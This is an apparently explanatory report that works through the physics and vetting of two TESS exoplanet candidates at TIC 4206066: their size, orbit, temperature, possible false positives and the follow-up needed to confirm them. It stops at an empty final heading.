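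The test is still useful because, as with Tripp's candidate, dips that keep to one schedule for years are unlikely to be noise, though an eclipsing binary would produce equally regular dips. New measurements avoid the problem of having seen the data first. Before TESS returned to the star, Rabtsevich published the times of the expected dips on Zenodo, a public research archive.

The accounts report no prediction test for the 11.13-day dips. The three data sets together should contain roughly ten of them, compared with about 33 for the inner candidate. If all ten are there, the dips in two data sets could still be used to predict those in the third. It would be sensible to remove the 3.18-day dips from the light curve first, to make sure the 11.13-day signal isn't left over from them.

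## What the dips imply about the two candidates

News reports give the inner candidate a period of 3.18 days, dips of about two hours, a size of 1.4 Earths and a temperature of about 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The period and dip length come directly from the light curve. Rabtsevich calculated the size and temperature, which also depend on the star, but none of the reports includes his working. They give only the period of the outer candidate, 11.13 days. All other properties below were calculated for this report unless a source is named.

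Without catalogue values for TIC 4206066, we can use two possible stars. One is a hypothetical star 0.9 times as wide and as heavy as the Sun, with a temperature of about 5,350 kelvin, which fits Wright's phrase "a little smaller than our own Sun". The other is a real star, TOI-4405, which NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-4405 Overview* lists at 0.69 solar radii and 4,361 kelvin. A star like that has about 0.7 times the Sun's mass. TOI-4405 also has a candidate planet, TOI-4405.02, which at 1.36 Earth radii is almost the same size as the inner candidate, so we can check the formulas against its listed values.

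### Size

Wright describes the inner candidate as just over 1.4 times "bigger than Earth", which could refer to its width or its volume. Darth Sahara specifies the radius. A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth has 2.7 times Earth's volume.

Astronomers get a planet's radius from the transit depth by rearranging the formula given earlier:

planet's radius in Earth radii ≈ 109 × star's radius in solar radii × √depth

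Nobody has published the depth of the dips, but the formula can also predict it from the radii of the planet and the star. A planet of 1.4 Earth radii would block about 200 ppm of the light from the star if its radius is 0.9 solar radii, or about 350 ppm if the star is like TOI-4405. Measuring the depth in the public data would therefore show roughly which stellar radius Rabtsevich used.

If he used 0.69 solar radii for the star and the true value is 0.9, the planet's radius would be 1.8 Earth radii instead of 1.4. If he used 0.9 and the true value is 0.69, the planet's radius would be only 1.1 Earth radii.

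A planet's radius is proportional to the square root of the dip's depth, so a small percentage error in the depth causes about half that error in the radius. Tripp measured the depth of the dips at GJ 774 to within 9 per cent, which contributes an error of only about 4 per cent to the planet's radius. The total error in the radius is about 9 per cent, and the rest comes mainly from uncertainty in the star's radius and the planet's path across the star's disc.

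The formula also treats the star as a disc of even brightness. Real stars look brighter in the middle than at the edge, an effect called limb darkening, so a planet that crosses near the middle blocks more light than its area alone would suggest. By area, TOI-4405.02 should cause a dip of about 326 ppm, but the archive lists 377 ppm. Limb darkening would produce a difference of about this size. Putting 377 ppm into the simple formula would give 1.46 Earth radii instead of 1.36, which is 7 per cent too much. Standard transit-fitting software allows for limb darkening, though it's unclear whether Rabtsevich used any.

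### Orbit and length of the dips

Kepler's third law gives the size of the orbit from the period and the star's mass:

(orbit's radius in AU)³ = star's mass in solar masses × (period in years)²

With a period of 3.18 days, the inner candidate would orbit at 0.041 astronomical units (AU, the distance between Earth and the Sun) from the star of 0.9 solar radii, or at 0.038 AU from a star like TOI-4405. Both are about a tenth of Mercury's distance from the Sun. Because the orbital distance barely depends on the choice of star, it is the inner candidate's best-known property after its period.

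At 0.041 AU the planet would move at about 140 kilometres per second, nearly five times as fast as Earth. The time it needs to cross the middle of the star's disc is

longest dip ≈ period × star's radius ÷ (π × orbit's radius)

This gives 2.5 hours for the 0.9-radius star and 2.1 hours for a star like TOI-4405. A planet that crosses above or below the middle of the disc has a shorter path, so its crossing time is multiplied by √(1 − b²), where the impact parameter b runs from 0 at the middle to 1 at the edge.

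The reported two-hour dip fits either star with an ordinary impact parameter b, which is how far from the centre of the star's disc the planet crosses, as a fraction of the star's radius. The value would be about 0.6 for the star of 0.9 solar radii and about 0.25 for a star like TOI-4405.

The dips rule out a much smaller star. Small stars are usually denser than the Sun, and at a given period a denser star has shorter transits. Tripp's candidate, for example, takes more than four days to orbit its red dwarf, but its transits last only 1.28 hours. If TIC 4206066's dips last a full two hours and the orbit is circular, the star must be at least 0.65 times as wide as the Sun. "About two hours" is a rounded figure, however, and if the dips last an hour and three quarters, the limit falls to 0.53. Assuming a circular orbit is reasonable because the star's tides tend to make such close orbits round.

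The shape of the dip could show where the planet crosses the star's disc, because a planet crossing near the edge takes longer to move fully onto the disc. But a planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would take only a little over two minutes to do so at the middle of the disc. TESS recorded a full-frame image every 200 seconds in Sector 98, so a single dip would include at most one image of the planet moving onto the disc. Overlaying many dips helps, because the images fall at different points in each one. Even so, a small planet's impact parameter, which measures how far from the centre of the disc it crosses, is often poorly known.

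### Temperature

A planet warms up until it gives off as much heat as it absorbs. If it spreads that heat evenly over its surface, it settles at its equilibrium temperature:

equilibrium temperature = star's temperature × √(star's radius ÷ (2 × orbit's radius)) × (1 − reflectivity)^¼

A planet's reflectivity is the share of starlight it reflects. Astronomers have not measured it for most small planets, so they assume a value. TOI-4405.02 receives 458 times as much starlight as Earth, which would heat a perfectly absorbing planet to about 1,290 kelvin. The archive lists 1,180 kelvin, which corresponds to a reflectivity of 30 per cent. Tripp's figure of 548 kelvin for the GJ 774 candidate corresponds to a reflectivity of zero. For the same planet, these two assumptions give temperatures about 9 per cent apart, which can mislead anyone comparing figures from different sources.

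The inner candidate would have an equilibrium temperature of 1,110 kelvin (about 1,540 degrees Fahrenheit) around the 0.9-radius star if it reflected 30 per cent of the starlight, and 1,210 kelvin if it reflected none. Both temperatures are far above the reported 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit (811 kelvin).

A star like TOI-4405 fits much better. It would heat the planet to 900 kelvin if the planet reflected no light, and to 825 kelvin (1,025 degrees Fahrenheit) if it reflected 30 per cent. The earlier estimate that the star would need 18 per cent of the Sun's luminosity assumed an orbit as wide as the planet would have around the Sun. The orbit around a lighter star is tighter, which lowers the required luminosity to about 15 per cent of the Sun's, close to that of TOI-4405.

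The simplest explanation is that Rabtsevich used catalogue values for a fairly cool star, about two-thirds as wide as the Sun, and assumed the usual 30 per cent reflectivity. Such a star would be a K dwarf, an orange star between the Sun and the red dwarfs in size and temperature. He could also have used a different formula or made a mistake. The star's catalogue temperature would probably settle the question.

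Wright calls the 1,000 degrees a surface temperature, but an equilibrium temperature can be very different from the temperature on the ground. Venus has an equilibrium temperature of about 230 kelvin, but its thick atmosphere keeps the surface near 735 kelvin. A planet as close to its star as the inner candidate would probably always keep the same side facing the star. Without an atmosphere to carry heat to the night side, the point directly under the star would be about 41 per cent hotter than the equilibrium temperature. It would reach about 1,170 kelvin with a star like TOI-4405, and nearly 1,570 kelvin with the 0.9-radius star, which is hot enough to melt many kinds of rock.

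### The outer candidate

None of the reports gives the outer candidate's size, or the depth and length of its dips. Its period is 3.5 times as long as the inner candidate's, so by Kepler's third law its orbit would be about 2.3 times as wide (3.5^(2/3)). Starlight weakens with the square of the distance, so the outer candidate would receive less than a fifth as much light as the inner one. Its equilibrium temperature would be about a third lower, or about 534 kelvin (500 degrees Fahrenheit) if the inner candidate's is 811 kelvin.

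The table compares the two possible stars. The temperatures assume a reflectivity of 30 per cent, and the longest dips assume a circular orbit and a path across the middle of the star's disc.

| Property | 0.9-radius star | Star like TOI-4405 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner candidate: depth at 1.4 Earth radii | 200 ppm | 350 ppm | – |
| Inner candidate: distance from star | 0.041 AU | 0.038 AU | – |
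| Inner candidate: longest dip | 2.5 hours | 2.1 hours | About 2 hours |
| Inner candidate: temperature | 1,110 K | 825 K | About 811 K |
| Inner candidate: starlight (Earth = 1) | 360 | 110 | – |
| Outer candidate: distance from star | 0.094 AU | 0.087 AU | – |
| Outer candidate: longest dip | 3.8 hours | 3.1 hours | – |
| Outer candidate: temperature | 730 K | 540 K | – |
| Outer candidate: starlight (Earth = 1) | 70 | 20 | – |

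A planet on the wider orbit moves more slowly, so its transits should last up to 1.5 times as long as the inner candidate's. The NASA Exoplanet Archive lists a similar case, TIC 206466666, where a validated planet crosses a star of 0.67 solar radii every 9.1 days and each transit lasts 2.56 hours. On an 11.13-day orbit with the same impact parameter, that planet's transits would last about 2.7 hours. Dips much longer than the limits in the table would be hard to explain with a planet on a circular orbit.

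The length of the inner dips also affects whether the outer candidate should transit. If both orbits lie in exactly the same plane, the outer planet's impact parameter is 2.3 times the inner one's. On the 0.9-radius star, an inner planet with two-hour transits has an impact parameter of about 0.6, so the outer planet would pass above or below the star and cause no dips. On a star like TOI-4405, it would still transit, for about 2.5 hours. If the outer candidate is real, this is another weak hint that the star is smaller. It is weak because the outer planet would also transit the 0.9-radius star if the orbits were tilted relative to each other by only about 1 degree, or if the inner dips lasted closer to two and a quarter hours.

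Rabtsevich finds the evidence for the outer candidate less convincing, and the smaller number of dips alone could explain why. Its longer transits only partly make up for this, so if the two planets were the same size, the outer one's combined signal would be about two-thirds as strong. To match the inner one's signal, it would need dips 1.5 times as deep, and so a radius about 1.7 times Earth's. If "less convincing" means a weaker signal, the outer candidate is probably smaller than that.

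A single bad stretch of data can also distort the average much more when there are few dips. Suppose an instrument fault causes one false dip of 1,000 ppm. Averaged with four stretches of normal starlight, it looks like a repeating dip of 200 ppm, as deep as a planet of 1.4 Earth radii would cause by crossing this star, which has 0.9 times the Sun's radius. For the inner candidate in Sector 98, it would be averaged with 16 normal stretches and add only about 60 ppm. Checking each of the outer candidate's dips separately is therefore especially important.

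Having few dips also makes it harder to match them across the years. If Rabtsevich could time each of the five in Sector 98 to within 10 minutes, the period would still be uncertain by about three minutes. Over the roughly 164 orbits back to late 2020, that uncertainty grows to almost nine hours in either direction. A dip lasting three and a half hours could fit in about five separate places in that window, which makes it more likely that noise will look like a match.

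In the worst case, the period itself is ambiguous. *A Compact Multi-Planet System of Three Transiting Giant Planets Around TIC118798035* (2025) describes a star that TESS observed in four sectors, each about two years after the last. The outermost planet transited only once in each of three sectors, and several periods fitted those dates. The period of the outer candidate at TIC 4206066 should be less ambiguous because Sector 98 lasted eight weeks. A planet with half that period, for example, would have caused about five extra dips in that sector.

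The innermost planet of TIC118798035 has a period of 11.5 days, close to the outer candidate's, but its dips are about 5,000 ppm deep and visible by eye. A planet of 1.4 Earth radii at TIC 4206066 would cause dips 14 to 25 times shallower. Detecting dips that shallow usually requires many transits. *Physical Vetting of the Ultra-Short-Period Sub-Earth TOI 864.01* (Cowing 2026) reports a dip of about 158 ppm that recurs every 12.5 hours. Researchers recovered it from 54 sectors of TESS data, which could include up to 2,800 transits, compared with about ten for the outer candidate.

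### Light from neighbouring stars

Because light from a neighbouring star makes a dip look too shallow, it also makes the planet seem smaller than it is:

true radius = apparent radius × √(total light ÷ light of the planet's star)

This assumes that the planet orbits the main star. If it orbits a fainter neighbour, both the true depth of the dip and the radius of the host star are different. Tripp's candidate would have a radius of 0.70 Earths if it orbited the brighter star of GJ 774 and 0.79 Earths if it orbited the fainter one. The two values are close because the fainter star is also smaller, which offsets much of the effect of a dip three times as deep.

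The standard TESS correction for neighbours' light often falls short. In *Hundreds of TESS exoplanets might be larger than we thought*, Han, Robertson and colleagues (2025) remeasured confirmed planets after using Gaia's positions and brightnesses to model and subtract the light of every nearby star. For 228 planets whose published radii relied on TESS data, those radii were too small by a median of 6.1 ± 0.3 per cent. A planet's density varies inversely with the cube of its radius, so the published densities were about 20 per cent too high.

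Two comparisons suggest that the older TESS sizes are at fault, not the new method. The new radii were close to those published from ground-based telescopes, differing by −1.3 ± 1.4 per cent. They were also close for 30 planets from the Kepler telescope, whose images are sharper, with a difference of 1.5 ± 1.4 per cent. Han and colleagues blame the standard TESS software's simulation of how starlight spreads across the pixels, which doesn't always match the real, irregular pattern. Stars about an arcminute away, or nearly three pixels, can still add light.

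If the inner candidate's size has the typical error, its true radius is about 1.49 Earths instead of 1.4. The error for an individual star like TIC 4206066 could easily be larger or smaller, and some of the planets in the study turned out to be smaller than published. An error of 6.1 per cent means that about 12 per cent of the measured light came from other stars and was not corrected for. A single neighbour supplying all of that light would be only about 2.2 magnitudes fainter than the target. TIC 4206066 is probably between magnitude 8 and 10, which is bright enough that such a neighbour would be easy to find in Gaia's catalogue unless it were very close to the star. However, Han and colleagues found no significant difference between the brighter and fainter halves of their sample, so the star's brightness doesn't necessarily protect it from this error.

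A close companion would be a more serious problem, because the catalogues may list the pair as one star. Han and colleagues cite an imaging survey that found close companions at 117 of 542 TESS planet hosts. Correcting for the companions' light increased the estimated radii of those hosts' planets by 11 per cent on average. In the extreme case of two equally bright stars, a planet would be √2 times as wide as it seemed, so the inner candidate's radius would be 2.0 Earth radii instead of 1.4.

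### What the size suggests about composition

Nobody has reported a mass for either candidate, so their densities are unknown. The inner candidate's size still gives some idea of what it could be made of. Among planets with measured masses, most with radii below about 1.5 times Earth's are dense enough to be mainly rock and iron. Many with radii above about 2 times Earth's are too light for that, and must contain a lot of water or have deep atmospheres of hydrogen and helium. Planets between these sizes are relatively rare, and astronomers call this gap the radius valley.

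At 1.4 times Earth's radius, the inner candidate is just below the valley, so it is most likely rocky. With Earth's mix of rock and iron, it would have about 3.5 times Earth's mass. Its average density would be about 7 grams per cubic centimetre, higher than Earth's 5.5 because its stronger gravity compresses the interior more.

Other compositions are possible at the same size. In a widely used model, a planet that is half water is about 24 per cent wider than a rocky one of the same mass. At 1.4 Earth radii, such a planet would have about 1.6 times Earth's mass and less than half the density of a rocky planet of that size. A smaller rocky planet under a thin layer of hydrogen could also look this wide, but strong radiation from the star tends to strip hydrogen from a planet this small and close. The inner candidate would receive 110 to 360 times as much starlight as Earth does, so it would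 probably lose such a layer early in the system's life.

The remaining uncertainty about the star affects this conclusion. Correcting for the typical TESS error found by Han and colleagues would move the inner candidate to the lower edge of the valley. If Rabtsevich used too small a radius for the star, the candidate's own radius could be 1.8 Earth radii, well inside the valley, where size is a poor guide to composition. Han and colleagues found that such corrections can change how a planet is classified even when its mass is known. Three planets in their sample, TOI-1078, TOI-1235 and TOI-4524, had seemed close to Earth in composition, but their corrected radii are a better fit for rock with an atmosphere.

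The outer candidate's composition can't be estimated without knowing its size, but it probably isn't a large, gas-rich planet. The planet that orbits TIC 206466666 every 9.1 days has a radius of 2.15 Earths. A planet of that size orbiting TIC 4206066 every 11.13 days would cause dips more than twice as deep as the inner candidate's. Even with fewer transits, its combined signal would be about one and a half times as strong. Rabtsevich would then have had better evidence for the outer candidate than for the inner one, unless the outer candidate only grazed the edge of the star.

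## What else could cause the dips, and how each cause is tested

A candidate can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, noise or the instrument produces an apparent dip although the star hasn't dimmed. In a false positive, the dimming is real but something other than a planet causes it. Rabtsevich's correct predictions for the inner candidate are evidence against noise but not against an eclipsing binary.

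The accounts describe only one of his 74 tests, so the last column below may leave out work that he did but nobody reported.

| Possible cause | Tests that need only existing data | Result reported for TIC 4206066 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or an instrument fault | Predict dips in data left out of the fit; scramble the data and search again | Correct predictions for the inner candidate only |
| The star's own variability | Check that the brightness is steady between dips | None |
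| Two stars eclipsing each other | Compare odd and even dips; look for a second eclipse; measure the dip's shape | None |
| A fainter eclipsing pair in the same pixel | Locate the lost light; measure the dip's shape | None |
| A planet orbiting a different star | Locate the lost light; compare the dip's length with the star's size | Only the length, about two hours |

### Noise and instrument faults

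A large search can find convincing dips in pure noise because it makes so many attempts. For each star, the program tries many periods and many times for the first dip. The number of independent attempts is roughly

independent attempts ≈ length of data × range of periods ÷ (length of dip)²

Searching Sector 98's 56 days of data for two-hour dips with periods between half a day and 16 days takes about 125,000 attempts per star, or 16 billion for 126,000 stars. The table shows how often purely random noise would exceed a given signal-to-noise ratio.

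| Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance per attempt | False alarms expected among 126,000 stars | False alarms expected at one chosen star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | About 4,500 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | About 16 | 0.0001 |
| 7.1 | 1 in 1.6 trillion | 0.01 | Less than 0.000001 |

The last column applies to the outer candidate if Rabtsevich looked for a second series only after choosing the star. In a search of a single star, noise would produce a ratio of 5 only about 4 per cent of the time, though the same ratio would be worthless as evidence in the main search.

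Real noise is worse than this because its fluctuations often last for hours, about as long as a transit, so averaging the measurements inside a dip removes less of it. Tschudi (2026), in *At the stellar noise frontier*, searched 121 small red dwarfs for transits and lowered each signal's signal-to-noise ratio to allow for this. If the brightness averaged over the length of a dip varies twice as much as independent noise would, the ratio halves. In the earlier example of 200 ppm dips, halving would lower the inner candidate's ratio from 16 to 8, just above the usual threshold of 7.1, and the outer candidate's from 9 to 4.5, well below it.

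Astronomers can use the star's own data to estimate how often its noise mimics a planet. Tschudi shifts the data in time, scrambles its rhythms and turns the light curve upside down. A transiting planet doesn't cause brief, regular brightenings, so any "transits" in the upside-down curve must come from something else, usually noise. Tripp's scrambling test on GJ 774 used 105 versions of the data, which was only enough to show that the chance of noise producing such a dip is below about 3 per cent. Anyone could run thousands of such trials on TIC 4206066.

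Instrument faults often affect many stars at once. Wanderers ruled out 301 single dips in its pilot search. Many happened at the same moment on many stars, and others were short gaps in the data. Comparing each of the outer candidate's few dips with the light curves of nearby stars would catch most faults of this kind.

Some of Tschudi's 18 checks need little more than the two published periods, and both candidates pass them. Neither period is close to half a day, one day or 13.7 days (the time TESS takes to orbit Earth), where false signals are common. The longer period is 3.5 times the shorter. On Tschudi's measure, that is 12.5 per cent away from the nearest whole multiple, and the minimum is 10 per cent. The orbits are also far enough apart to be stable. If each planet had three times Earth's mass, the gap between them would be about 40 times their Hill radius, a measure of how far their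 gravity reaches. Tschudi requires 3.5.

### How often other searches were wrong

Tschudi reports false alarms at 17.4 per cent of stars (21 out of 121), not of candidates, with a 95 per cent range of 11.6 to 25.1 per cent. The survey found 20 signals at 16 stars, so false alarms at this rate could account for all of them. Tschudi found that none of the signals clearly exceeds the noise level of its own star, and gave only two the highest grade for reliability. The same software had recovered all 16 known planets in a test on ten systems, so a search can do well on known planets and still return mostly noise when it looks for weaker signals.

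A rate of 17.4 per cent would mean about 22,000 false alarms in Sector 98, far more than the 250 to 1,450 signals estimated earlier. Tschudi's stars were a deliberately hard test, because they are cool red dwarfs, many of them active, and TESS had observed them in only a few sectors. The search also covered periods of up to 100 days, and a planet with such a long period transits only a few times. TIC 4206066 is larger, and the inner candidate's short period gives dozens of chances to see a dip.

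In the Wanderers pilot, all 23 strong repeating signals among 1,998 stars failed the tests for a planet. Seventeen came from pulsating stars, three were data artifacts, one was an eclipsing pair, one was a set of inconsistent dips and one was light from a neighbouring star. Known planets had already been set aside, so none could appear among the 23. The sample is also small. Even if one in eight such signals were a planet, all 23 would fail about 5 per cent of the time.

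Neither rate applies directly to TIC 4206066, because Rabtsevich chose it after several rounds of selection and found the 3.18-day dips again in older data. These steps should have removed most of the noise that a first pass picks up, but they would have removed far fewer eclipsing binaries.

### The star's own variability

Some stars pulsate every few hours, and their troughs in brightness can line up when a program folds the light curve at a planet-like period. For example, a star that pulsates every 4.24 hours completes 18 cycles in 3.18 days, so its light curve folded at 3.18 days would contain 18 troughs. A planet would cause a single dip in otherwise steady brightness. Most stars that pulsate strongly on this timescale are hotter than the Sun, so pulsation is unlikely to explain the dips of TIC 4206066, which is a little smaller than the Sun.

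Starspots don't fit the inner dips well either. A spot typically stays in view for about half of each rotation, which would be around 38 hours if the star rotated every 3.18 days. PCWPlus.hu reports that the dips last two hours. Spots also form and fade over weeks or months, so they are unlikely to cause dips on the same regular schedule from 2018 to January 2026.

Spots could still mislead indirectly, because a program that imperfectly removes the slow changes they cause may leave small wiggles that look like shallow dips. Tschudi compares each signal before and after this cleaning and rejects it if the ratio exceeds 2.5. The outer candidate needs this check more, because a few badly cleaned stretches could account for much of its signal.

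### Two stars eclipsing each other

Even the smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter. If one passed fully in front of a star 0.9 times as wide as the Sun, it would block about 12,000 ppm of the light, 60 times the 200 ppm expected from the inner candidate. A second star could cause a dip that small only by grazing the edge of the star's disc. Grazing eclipses are usually short and V-shaped, while a small planet's transit has steep sides and a nearly flat bottom.

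Two stars eclipse each other twice per orbit, so dips every 3.18 days could also come from a pair of stars with a 6.36-day orbit. The two stars are rarely identical, so every other dip would usually be a little deeper. To check for this, astronomers average the depths of the odd-numbered and even-numbered dips separately. Tschudi rejects a signal if the two averages differ by more than three times the margin of error.

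A shallow signal can pass this comparison because the data are too noisy to show a difference. With the noise assumed earlier, the 17 inner dips in Sector 98 would reveal only differences larger than about 75 ppm, over a third of the depth of a 200 ppm dip. The five outer dips would reveal only differences larger than about 140 ppm.

The comparison is more useful for checking whether the outer series is left over from the inner one. Two outer cycles last as long as seven inner cycles. If one outer dip coincides with an inner dip, the next falls midway between two inner dips, and the one after that coincides again. A leftover signal would therefore alternate between dips of about 200 ppm and no dip, a difference large enough to show up even with five dips.

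Astronomers also look for a second, shallower eclipse. When the fainter star in an unequal pair passes behind the brighter one, the total light drops again, usually half an orbit after the main dip. A planet also passes behind its star, but the inner candidate would reflect at most about 2 ppm of the starlight, too little for TESS to detect the loss. Tschudi rejects any signal whose second dip is more than a tenth as deep as the first. For a 200 ppm transit that limit is 20 ppm, and data from Sector 98 alone would be enough to measure the second dip to within about 12 ppm. Combining all three data sets would make the test more useful. Finding no second eclipse would still not rule out every binary, because in a tilted, elongated orbit it may never happen.

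### Another star in the same pixel

The dips may instead come from a fainter star whose light falls in the same TESS pixels. The target's light then dilutes the eclipse:

observed depth ≈ true depth × fainter star's share of the light

A deep eclipse can look like a tiny transit in this way. The table shows how much a neighbour would have to dim to cause an observed dip of 200 ppm.

| Neighbour's brightness compared with the target | Difference in magnitude | Dimming needed |
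|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.5 | 0.2 per cent |
| One hundredth | 5 | 2 per cent |
| One thousandth | 7.5 | 20 per cent |
| One five-thousandth | 9.2 | 100 per cent |

If TIC 4206066 is between magnitude 8 and 10, even a star as faint as magnitude 17 to 19 could cause the dips. Gaia's catalogue includes stars fainter than that, so it should list every star bright enough to cause them, except those very close to the target.

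The shape of the dip can shorten the list of neighbouring stars that might be causing it. The wider the passing object is compared with its star, the longer it takes to move onto the disc. Suppose the overlaid dips show that the brightness takes at most ten minutes of the two-hour dip to fall. The object is then at most 9 per cent as wide as its star and blocks no more than about 0.8 per cent of that star's light. To produce the observed 200 ppm dip, the star would have to supply at least 2.4 per cent of the total light, so it could be no more than four magnitudes fainter than the target, and far fewer neighbours are that bright.

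Another test locates the star that dimmed. A program subtracts the average image during the dips from the average image just before and after them. Most of the starlight cancels, leaving a bright spot at that star's position. TESS pixels are coarse, but if the signal is strong, the program can locate the spot's centre to within a fraction of a pixel. Tschudi rejects a signal if the spot is more than five times the margin of error from the target.

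When two stars are close together, as in GJ 774, it is difficult to tell which one the dips come from. Tripp measured a dip of only 109 ± 115 ppm in the fainter star, about a tenth of what a planet there would have to cause. But in the 2026 data alone, 40 per cent of the drop in light was at the fainter star's position. The probability that the brighter star is the host ranges from 59 to 97 per cent, depending on how the light is modelled.

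The dips could also come from a planet orbiting an unseen companion of TIC 4206066. The duration of the dips makes a small companion less likely, because most red dwarfs are narrower than the minimum width calculated earlier. A companion nearly as large as the target is still possible.

### Checks with other telescopes

Telescopes on the ground produce much sharper images than TESS, so astronomers can use them to observe each neighbour separately at the predicted time of a dip. For most neighbours, it's enough to check that the brightness stays constant. A neighbour a thousand times fainter than the target would have to lose a fifth of its light to cause the dip, which a modest telescope could detect if the star isn't too faint. Astronomers can rule out neighbours this way even when the target's own dip is too shallow to measure from the ground.

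Giant planets are easier to observe directly because their dips are typically 30 to 50 times as deep as the inner candidate's should be. According to NASA, a network of citizen scientists helped confirm one such planet, TIC 393818343 b. A similar observation of TIC 4206066 would require a space telescope or exceptionally precise measurements from the ground.

A star very close to the target blends into it even in ordinary ground-based images. High-resolution imaging can reveal such a star by reducing the blur from Earth's atmosphere, either with a mirror that changes shape many times a second or by combining thousands of very short exposures. The old photographs mentioned earlier can also help.

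A spectrum can reveal a companion that is too close to the star for these images to separate. Two stars of similar brightness produce two sets of spectral lines, and a single spectrum may show both. A companion too faint for that can still be detected because its gravity moves the star. A companion with a tenth of the Sun's mass on a 3.18-day orbit would move TIC 4206066 back and forth at about 14 kilometres per second. Two spectra taken 1.6 days apart, when the star is moving fastest toward us and fastest away from us, would show this motion clearly.

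### Statistical validation

TRICERATOPS, a free program that both Tripp and Tschudi used, calculates the probability that a dip is a false positive. It starts from the folded light curve and a list of nearby stars that could cause the dip. For each star, it considers a planet, an eclipsing binary and versions of both with an unseen companion. It then simulates many random systems of each type and measures how well they reproduce the dip. Each explanation gets a weight based on how well it fits and how common such systems are:

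probability of an explanation = its weight ÷ total weight of all explanations

The program's developers count a planet as validated if the total probability of a false positive is below 1.5 per cent and the part due to nearby stars is below 0.1 per cent. Tripp's candidate, at 26 per cent, is far above the limit. High-resolution images or spectra lower the probability by ruling out other explanations for the dips.

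RAVEN, the machine-learning alternative described earlier, was trained on hundreds of thousands of simulations, according to the University of Warwick's *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets in NASA’s TESS data*. It also searches for the signals and vets them, so its developers can test the whole process on simulated planets and see which ones it misses. Of the 118 planets it validated, 31 were newly detected.

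The starting odds for a planet are reasonable. The RAVEN team estimates that 9 to 10 per cent of Sun-like stars have a planet with a period of less than 16 days. If all 126,000 stars were Sun-like, about 12,000 would have such a planet. Roughly 600 to 1,300 of these planets would cross their stars as seen from Earth, depending on how close they orbit. Many of these would be too small, or their stars too faint, for TESS to detect.

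A second planet would make the first more likely to be real. False positives are scattered roughly at random among stars, while planets often occur together, so two unrelated false positives at the same star are rare. This argument applies only if the outer dips are real and independent of the inner ones. TRICERATOPS doesn't include noise among its explanations, so a low false-positive probability would mean little for the outer candidate until better tests had ruled out a false alarm.

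### Professional searches of the same star

The accounts don't report whether professional searches had flagged TIC 4206066, but at least one search almost certainly included it. For *The T16 Planet Hunt* (2026), Roth, Hartman and colleagues produced nearly 84 million light curves of stars that TESS observed in its first year, down to magnitude 16. TESS observed TIC 4206066 in 2018, and the star is probably hundreds of times brighter than that limit. Both candidates' periods fall within the search's range of half a day to 27 days.

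RAVEN may have searched this star too. Its search used 2.2 million stars from the mission's first four years, which included the 2018 and 2020 observations, and both candidates' periods are below its 16-day limit. TESS also has two official pipelines. SPOC searches the stars with two-minute data and a selection of those in the full-frame images. MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline searches the full-frame images for planets around brighter stars, and TIC 4206066 is probably bright enough to be included.

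If none of these searches flagged the star, the dips may have been too weak to detect in the earlier data. Suppose a single dip from the inner candidate has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5. Eight dips in a normal sector would give a combined ratio of 7.07, just below the usual threshold of 7.1, while the 17 dips in Sector 98 would give 10.3. A search that treated each sector separately could have missed the signal in the 2018 and 2020 data but found it easily in Sector 98. That sector had been public for only about half a year when Rabtsevich searched it, and neither RAVEN's published search nor T16 used data that recent.

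A detected signal doesn't always become an official candidate. The dips at GJ 774 crossed SPOC's detection threshold but never became a TESS Object of Interest, and the same could have happened at TIC 4206066. Or a professional search may have found the dips and rejected them as a false positive. Checking the star's number against the published candidate lists and the pipelines' public detection records would be a good start, though search teams may not publish their reasons for rejecting a signal.

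### Measuring the mass

The most direct test is to measure how fast the planet's pull moves the star. For a circular orbit seen nearly edge-on, the star's top speed is

speed in metres per second ≈ 0.09 × planet's mass in Earth masses ÷ (star's mass in solar masses^⅔ × period in years^⅓)

If the inner candidate has three times Earth's mass, it would move a star as heavy as the Sun at about 1.3 metres per second, and a star with 0.8 times the Sun's mass at about 1.5. A star like TOI-4405, with about 0.7 times the Sun's mass, would move at 1.7. These speeds are roughly walking pace and shift the wavelengths of the starlight by about five parts in a billion.

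The best spectrographs can measure such a shift, but only with many observations. For measurements spread evenly around the orbit,

error in the star's speed ≈ error of one measurement × √(2 ÷ number of measurements)

If the star has 0.9 solar masses, its expected speed is 1.4 metres per second. Measuring that speed to within 20 per cent would take about 26 observations if each had an error of 1 metre per second, and about 100 if each had an error of 2 metres per second. Spots and gas movements on the star's surface can easily add errors of 1 to 2 metres per second. A measurement to within 20 per cent would be enough to tell some compositions apart. At 1.4 Earth radii, a planet with Earth's mix of rock and iron would move this star at about 1.6 metres per second, and one that is half water would move it at about 0.7 metres per second.

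The outer candidate's mass would be harder to measure. With the same assumed mass and its longer period, it would move the star at only about 0.9 metres per second. Many stars a little smaller than the Sun also rotate in 10 to 40 days, and spots on a rotating star can produce a signal that looks like a planet's pull. If TIC 4206066 rotates in about 11 days, its spots could produce a signal with nearly the same period as the outer candidate.

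### An example of validation at a similar distance

TOI-7166 b is a planet about 35 parsecs away, almost exactly as far as TIC 4206066. Its discoverers, Barkaoui, Pozuelos and colleagues, validated it without measuring its mass. They combined TESS data, spectra, high-contrast images, old photographs, ground-based observations of the transits in several colours, and a statistical calculation.

TIC 4206066 would need much the same evidence, but its transits would be harder to observe. TOI-7166 b orbits a small red dwarf and is about 8 per cent as wide as its star, so it blocks nearly 7,000 ppm of the star's light, 20 to 35 times as much as the inner candidate would block. However, TIC 4206066 should look much brighter than a red dwarf at the same distance, which makes spectroscopy easier. Barkaoui and colleagues consider TOI-7166 bright enough for radial-velocity measurements, which would give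 the planet's mass and density.

### Why confirmation is slow

Work like this takes many people and several telescopes. The paper on TOI-7166 b, for example, has 40 authors. Of the obstacles Hardegree-Ullman listed for Wright, competition for telescope time probably matters most for TIC 4206066, because a candidate that needs 26 to 100 precise spectra competes with planets whose stronger signals require far fewer.

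Most of the tests in the first table are part of the basic vetting, where Hardegree-Ullman expects AI tools to be useful. An agent such as Claude Code could compare odd- and even-numbered dips, search for a second eclipse, find where in the images the light is lost and run TRICERATOPS, using public data and existing software. It could also publish the code and results so that astronomers could check them before deciding whether to use telescope time on the star.

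## The predicted transits and the professional follow-up

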